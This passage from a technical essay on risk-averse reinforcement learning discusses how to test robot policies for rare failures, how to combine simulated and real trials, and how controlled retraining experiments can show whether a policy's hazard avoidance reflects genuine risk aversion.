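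The simulated results average five seeds, and the differences in failures between RACER and SAC are large compared with the variation between seeds. On flat ground, RACER had 69 failures, compared with 108 without the gradual speed limit and 122 without its allowance for epistemic uncertainty, so both features probably helped. WCSAC's cheetah also had few failures, but it hardly moved.

The evidence from the real car is much weaker. The paper's table lists four failures for SAC and two for RACER. If both algorithms were equally likely to cause each of the six failures, SAC would still cause at least four of them 34% of the time. According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures by more than half, but the reduction in the table is exactly half. High-speed failures are more relevant to damage, but there were only two.

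None of these counts measures how often the finished policy crashes. A useful test on this car would take about 13 minutes, enough for 149 laps at RACER's final lap time of 5.2 seconds. If the laps were independent and none had a crash, the tester could exclude a crash rate of 2% or more per lap on that course. The result wouldn't apply to another course, wet ground or worn tyres.

Simulation can add more test conditions, but it may be least accurate near failure. A simulator adjusted to match ordinary driving may still get a crash wrong, because a crash involves skidding, impacts and bending parts that ordinary driving rarely produces. A tester should therefore compare the simulator with real near misses, such as brief skids, as well as with normal operation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, trained a robot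 arm in simulation to fit a wrench onto a nut and report that real friction and deformation differed greatly from the simulation. They also rejected reachability analysis because it requires an explicit description of the uncertainty, which they didn't have for the real robot.

### Combining many simulated trials with few real ones

A tester can use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions. They run n conditions both in reality and in simulation, and N further conditions in simulation only. The estimate is

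average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs + average of simulated over all n + N conditions

Suppose a policy fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated episodes. In 100 of the same conditions, the real robot fails five times and the simulated one three times. Adding this difference of 2 percentage points to the simulated rate gives an estimated real failure rate of 4%. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is biased, as long as the tester chooses the real trials at random.

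Simulation makes the estimate more precise only if it predicts which real trials will go badly, not just the overall failure rate. If real and simulated outcomes each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. If the failure rate is 2% in both, the simulator would have to predict slightly more than half of the real failures individually.

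Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up objects, scoring each attempt from 0 to 1 to allow for partial success. Using 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, plus 700 tested only in simulation, reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. Each real score was the average of five attempts, so the 60 objects required 300 physical trials. Across this experiment and one with another policy, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by 20% to 25%. The guarantee assumes that all objects come from one distribution, but the additional simulated objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones.

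The method gave no benefit when the other policy started only from three easy positions. The policy usually succeeded from these positions, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The same problem arises with a policy that rarely fails, because most of its outcomes are alike and the simulator has to predict the few exceptions. If none of the paired trials fails in reality or in simulation, the estimated correction is zero even if the simulator misses an important danger.

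*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for fine manipulation, with simulated scenes built from photographs by 3D Gaussian splatting. It calculates separate confidence intervals for the correction and the simulated average, then adds them. Badithela and colleagues also tried this version and found that its intervals narrowed more slowly as they added simulations.

Both papers estimate averages, but a tester can adapt the method to the tail by estimating the average shortfall below a return level ν chosen before the test. An upper bound on this average gives a lower bound on CVaR of ν − E[(ν − R)⁺]/α, with the upper bound substituted for the expectation. Dividing by α magnifies any error in the upper bound. For policy A with ν = 100 and α = 0.1, the true average shortfall is 10, which gives the exact CVaR of 0. If the tester can only show that the average shortfall is at most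 15, the lower bound on CVaR drops to −50. The tester also needs to know how low the return can go, and a real crash can be worse than anything in the simulator.

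## Does avoiding the region show that the policy is risk-averse?

A low entry rate or a high CVaR describes what a policy does, but not why. An agent is risk-averse if it gives up some mean return to make its bad episodes better. Choosing policy B, which always earns 85, over policy A, which averages 90 but earns −400 in 2% of episodes, would be an example. But an agent can also stay out of the hazard region for other reasons:

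- It never learned the faster route.
- It barely moves.
- Its training data or its starting policy already avoided the region.
- Its algorithm learns better in general, so its policy has fewer accidents of every kind.
- The average penalty is so large that the detour has the higher mean as well.

### Learning only from failures

Greenberg and colleagues explain how risk-averse training can itself prevent an agent from learning a good route. A standard CVaR policy gradient runs N episodes, finds the return q at the edge of the worst fraction α, and updates the policy in the direction

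(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(τᵢ), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q

∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction that makes the actions in episode i more likely. Since Rᵢ − q is never positive, the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely. It ignores the better episodes, including the successful ones. The paper calls this "blindness to success".

Learning can also stop completely. If all the worst episodes have the same return, Rᵢ − q is zero for each of them, so the update is zero too. Suppose a share β of episodes, larger than α, has the same lowest return. The paper proves that the probability of escaping within n updates is at most n × exp(−2N(β − α)²). With N = 400 episodes per update, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is at most about 1 in 80 million.

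This happened in the guarded maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and an agent loses one point per step, up to 32, so an agent that avoids the guard but never reaches the target always scores −32. Early in training, about 70% of episodes took the short route past the guard and 10% took the long one. The CVaR algorithm, with α = 0.05, learned to avoid the guard, and the share of long-route episodes rose to as much as 50%. But none of the long-route episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. The worst episodes soon all scored −32, and the final policy avoided the guard without reaching the target.

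The failed policy always avoids the region, and its worst returns are higher than the short route's. In the worst 5% of short-route episodes, the agent loses an average of about 76 points to the guard, which brings the average return below −60. The failed policy never reaches the goal and scores −32, while the long route scores at least −16. A tester who compared the failed policy with a risk-neutral agent only on guard encounters and CVaR could mistake this failure for successful risk aversion.

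Greenberg and colleagues fixed the problem with an algorithm called CeSoR (cross-entropy soft risk), which learned the long route. CeSoR changes training in two ways. It starts with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. It also uses the cross-entropy method to make guards more common and their penalties larger during training, and reweights the episodes to compensate.

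Versions with only one of the changes failed. Without the gradual change in α, the agent again failed to learn from its successes. Without the extra guards, it learned the short route while α was high and had stopped trying the long one by the time α was low. A larger batch would not have helped, and starting from a risk-neutral policy only encouraged the short route. The reason the extra guards help so much is less clear, because exact weights would cancel their effect on the average update. They may help by making the updates less noisy, or because the program limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which gives guarded episodes extra influence.

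Another task in the same paper required a car to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. The standard CVaR algorithm avoided collisions by keeping too far back, and its average return in the worst 1% of episodes was lower than that of a risk-neutral algorithm.

Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, offer another remedy. Their agent tries to minimize its average shortfall below a target return, and the program draws a different target for each training episode. A low target makes the agent cautious, while a target above every possible return makes it risk-neutral, so the agent also tries bolder behaviour. In a small grid with obstacles, the agent found the safer path only when it also started from predictions trained on a risk-neutral policy.

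The difference between this result and the failed warm start in the guarded maze may come from how the two methods learn. Kim and Min's method reuses stored episodes, good and bad, to learn predictions for many targets, whereas the CVaR gradient uses only the worst episodes of the current policy. Their policy is also unlikely to have inherited its avoidance from the starting policy, which took the riskier path.

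However, the improvement in the tail was small, with an average return in the worst tenth of episodes of −55.8, compared with −58.4 for the risk-neutral policy. Hitting an obstacle subtracts about 50 points and every other move subtracts 1, so a collision after five moves scores about −55 and one after eight scores about −58. Part of the gain could therefore come from colliding sooner instead of less often.

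### Avoiding what is unfamiliar

An agent that learns from recordings may avoid a region because the recorded trajectories stay outside it. Offline algorithms commonly keep the new policy close to the recorded actions because their predictions for other actions are unreliable. If every recording follows policy B's detour, such an algorithm will probably learn the detour whether or not it is risk-averse.

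*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) deliberately uses risk aversion to keep the policy away from regions where the recordings are sparse. Its algorithm, 1R2R, trains several models of the environment on the recordings and uses them to generate imagined episodes. At each imagined step, it samples several possible next states and gives more weight to those with low predicted value. Where the recordings are sparse, the models' predictions differ, so the range of outcomes is wide and the policy learns to stay away.

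Under simplifying assumptions, the paper shows that CVaR at 0.1 reduces the value of an action by

1.755 × |K| × √(σ_E² + σ_A²)

where σ_A is the standard deviation due to chance, σ_E is the disagreement among the models, and K converts a change of state into a change of value. With K = 1, an action whose outcome really varies by 10 loses 17.5 points. So does an action with a perfectly predictable outcome about which the models disagree by 10. The agent can therefore avoid a region because it is unfamiliar, even if it is harmless. More recordings from the region would reduce σ_E but not σ_A, so retraining with them would help to distinguish the two causes.

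The paper's tests on standard MuJoCo tasks show that this second effect, in which risk weighting keeps the policy close to familiar data, is important. Transitions in these tasks are deterministic, so risk-averse training has little randomness to avoid. Even so, removing the risk weighting made training on recordings of random behaviour break down for two of the three simulated bodies.

### A stronger learner

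Rigter and colleagues also pushed the hopper and the walker with random forces at two strengths. The table gives normalized CVaR at 0.1 for policies trained on a mixture of expert and less skilled recordings. CQL and TD3+BC are risk-neutral offline algorithms.

| Body and force | 1R2R | 1R2R without risk weighting | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderate | 65.4 | 32.6 | 60.6 | 54.2 |
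| Hopper, high | 35.5 | 30.5 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| Walker, moderate | 34.8 | training failed | 72.3 | 68.4 |
| Walker, high | 10.8 | training failed | 55.5 | 60.2 |

Both risk-neutral algorithms had better tails than 1R2R in three of the four tests. The paper suggests that algorithms which learn a model of the environment do worse on mixed recordings. These robots also can't take a detour. Like policy C, they get into trouble when they lose control, so steadier control improves both the mean and the tail. A good tail in such a task is evidence of skill, which a risk-neutral algorithm also has reason to learn.

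In a simulated HIV treatment task, a risk-neutral algorithm called RAMBO nearly matched 1R2R on both CVaR (52.5 versus 53.9) and mean return (73.3 versus 73.5). However, the risk-neutral results may partly reflect selection for safety, because the researchers chose each algorithm's settings by its CVaR.

A currency-trading task gave clearer evidence of risk aversion. The agent had to exchange 100 units of one currency for another before a deadline, at a randomly changing rate. 1R2R had a mean return of 78.8 and a CVaR of 64.0 with risk weighting, compared with 99.7 and 31.4 without it. The weighted version gave up average return for higher returns in its worst episodes, which skill alone would not explain.

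*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* compares risk-averse algorithms with risk-neutral counterparts on the cheetah, hopper and walker, using the random penalties of Armengol Urpí and colleagues. Its objective gives CVaR at 0.2 a weight of 0.8 and the mean a weight of 0.2. In the table below, the risk-neutral algorithms are TD3 for online training and TD3BC for offline training, which uses recordings. The last column gives an earlier risk-averse method, DSAC online and O-RAAC offline. Each cell shows the mean and then CVaR at 0.2, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

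| Training | Body | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse version | Earlier risk-averse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | HalfCheetah | 82 / 76 | 98 / 93 | 79 / 70 |
| Online | Hopper | 100 / 95 | 101 / 99 | 54 / 47 |
| Online | Walker | 82 / 67 | 97 / 94 | 80 / 27 |
| Recordings | HalfCheetah | 53 / 43 | 53 / 39 | 52 / 19 |
| Recordings | Hopper | 68 / 57 | 54 / 43 | 37 / 27 |
| Recordings | Walker | 86 / 70 | 89 / 82 | 26 / 6 |

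On the hopper recordings, the new risk-averse algorithm's tail score was 16 points higher than O-RAAC's. Removing the risk-averse objective raised the score by another 13 points, so better risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the gain. TD3BC, which ignores risk, also had a better tail score than O-RAAC on all three bodies. The paper attributes part of the new algorithm's advantage to the strength of the underlying offline algorithms. It also suggests that the lowest quantiles are hard to estimate from recordings, so an objective that relies on them can make the policy worse.

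In online training, the risk-averse version improved the tail for the cheetah and the walker, but it also raised the mean by about 15 points. TD3 is trained to maximize the mean, so it had not done as well on its own objective as it could have. Besides having a different objective, the risk-averse version also predicted a full distribution of returns and received the reward collected so far as an input. The results for a second pair of algorithms were mixed. According to the paper, risk aversion improved both pairs on the walker, but the second pair's CVaR there was 84.8 with risk aversion and 85.1 without, and the mean was also lower with risk aversion.

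### Penalties that deter a risk-neutral agent

If policy A's penalty occurred in 4% of episodes instead of 2%, a risk-neutral agent would also choose B, so an entry rate of zero would not distinguish it from a risk-averse agent. The penalized cheetah task has the same problem because the penalties usually exceed the reward from the extra speed. In Tetteh and Fleming's ablations, penalizing mean cost was enough to keep tail costs at safe levels on two locomotion tasks.

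### Control experiments

A tester can't tell which of these causes was at work from one frozen policy, because it shows only the choice that training produced in one task. The tester has to train the same algorithm under several conditions and see when the choice changes. The table gives the mean and CVaR at 0.1 for the short route and the detour, and the route a competent agent should choose.

| Condition | Short route | Detour | Risk-neutral choice | Choice at α = 0.1 |
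|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 500 in 2% of crossings | 90 / 0 | 85 / 85 | short | detour |
| No penalty | 100 / 100 | 85 / 85 | short | short |
| Penalty of 10 in every crossing | 90 / 90 | 85 / 85 | short | short |
| Penalty of 20 in half of crossings | 90 / 80 | 85 / 85 | short | detour |
| Penalty of 5,000 in 0.2% of crossings | 90 / 0 | 85 / 85 | short | detour |
| Penalty of 500 in 4% of crossings | 80 / −100 | 85 / 85 | detour | detour |
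| Region moved to the detour, 2% penalty | 100 / 100 | 75 / −15 | short | short |

The tester trains a risk-neutral twin with the same networks, data, training time and method of choosing settings as the original agent, but with α = 1. If the twin takes the short route and the original takes the detour, the difference in α is the likely cause. If both take the detour, something other than α is keeping them out of the region. If both take the short route, the risk-averse objective had no visible effect. If the twin fails to learn, as on the walker recordings, the comparison can't show whether risk aversion caused the detour, because the risk weighting may only have made training stable.

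One test is to retrain the agent without the penalty. If it still takes the detour, it was not avoiding the penalty. It may be unable to learn the short route, or its data may not contain that route. If it switches to the short route, it can learn that route, but this doesn't show that it is risk-averse, because a risk-neutral agent deterred by the 4% penalty would switch too. The agent has to be retrained because a frozen policy that doesn't observe its rewards will behave the same without the penalty. If the agent is trained on recorded data, the tester also has to remove the penalties from the recorded rewards.

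One test is to vary how often the penalty occurs while keeping its average fixed. Suppose crossing incurs a penalty of 10/p points with probability p, so the average penalty is always 10 and a risk-neutral agent should always take the short route. When p is at least 0.1, the short route's CVaR at 0.1 is 100 − 10/p, which exceeds the detour's 85 if p is above two-thirds. The risk-averse agent should cross when p is above that threshold and take the detour when it is below. If the agent takes the detour even when a penalty of 10 is certain, risk aversion is not the reason. If it crosses when p is 0.2%, it may never have met the penalty in training, because 1,000 training crossings have a 13.5% chance of containing none.

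**A moved or mirrored region.** If the tester moves the hazard onto the detour and retrains, every competent agent should learn to take the short route. An agent that still takes the detour does so out of habit or because of a gap in its data. Mirroring the noisy zone in the cheetah tasks would likewise expose a policy that avoided the zone only because it tended to run right. The tester can also move the region without retraining the policy, but this tests whether the policy can sense the hazard. A policy that memorized the old position will enter the new region even if its training was risk-averse.

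Varying α can test whether risk aversion explains the avoidance. With a detour worth 85, the agent should switch to it as α falls below 0.67, where policy B's CVaR overtakes A's. With a detour worth 60, it should switch at 0.25. Checking several detours tests a much more specific prediction than a single comparison between α = 1 and α = 0.1. If avoidance doesn't change with α, or changes in the wrong direction, some other part of the training is probably responsible.

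The portfolio experiment in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* varied risk aversion in steps by changing the weight on CVaR instead of α. The agent divided money among US shares, gold and cash, and learned from recorded market data. These are its results on later data not used in training, scaled so that a risk-neutral expert's mean is 100.

| Weight on CVaR at 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
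|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.2 | 97.7 | 96.3 | 94.3 | 84.5 | 87.4 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 30.7 | 33.2 |

The version with no weight on CVaR differs only in being risk-neutral. As the weight rose, the tail improved at every step and the mean fell at every step except the last, as expected if the policy was becoming more risk-averse. Results at the largest weight were unreliable, with a standard deviation of 40.6 across seeds. The largest fall in portfolio value at that weight was about 24%, the same as for the risk-neutral version. O-RAAC's cheetah results, by contrast, did not follow the predicted order when α changed.

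A weaker agent may enter the region less often because it does less of everything. To control for this, the tester can compare versions of two agents that have the same mean return on new episodes. If one enters the region far less often, low return can't explain the difference. For example, an agent that takes the short route but loses five points on the way has a mean of 85, the same as B, but enters the region every time. This comparison doesn't show that either agent would give up return for safety, so the tester still needs the risk-neutral twin at its best.

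A small experiment can combine several of these controls. The tester trains agents with α = 1 and α = 0.1 under three conditions: no penalty, a guaranteed penalty of 10, and a 2% chance of a penalty of 500. Only the agents trained with α = 0.1 and the rare penalty should take the detour. With five seeds for each combination, the experiment takes 30 training runs.

### Does the reason matter to a user?

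Someone who needs a safe robot doesn't need to know why its policy avoids the region, as long as the policy is frozen and used under the test conditions. Policy B never enters the region and always earns 85, whether it came from risk-averse training or from recordings of a cautious driver. This user would do better to spend a limited budget on more test episodes than on 30 training runs.

The reason for avoiding the region matters when the task, the region or the penalty changes, especially if the agent will be retrained. Suppose a risk-neutral agent takes the detour because the penalty of 500 occurs in 4% of crossings. If its owner adds a bonus of 10 points for the short route, that route's mean rises to 90 and the retrained agent will cross the region. At α = 0.1 the short route's CVaR is still −90, so a risk-averse agent should continue to avoid it. The two agents would also behave differently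 if the penalty became ten times as large but twenty times as rare. The average loss would fall from 20 points to 10, and the risk-neutral agent would start crossing a region where one accident carries a penalty of 5,000.

A robot that stayed out of the region because it barely moved may enter once its owner increases the reward for speed. A robot that copied a detour from its recordings will keep following that detour even if the hazard moves onto it. If the hazard disappears, an agent that never learned the short route will keep taking the longer one and losing 15 points per episode.
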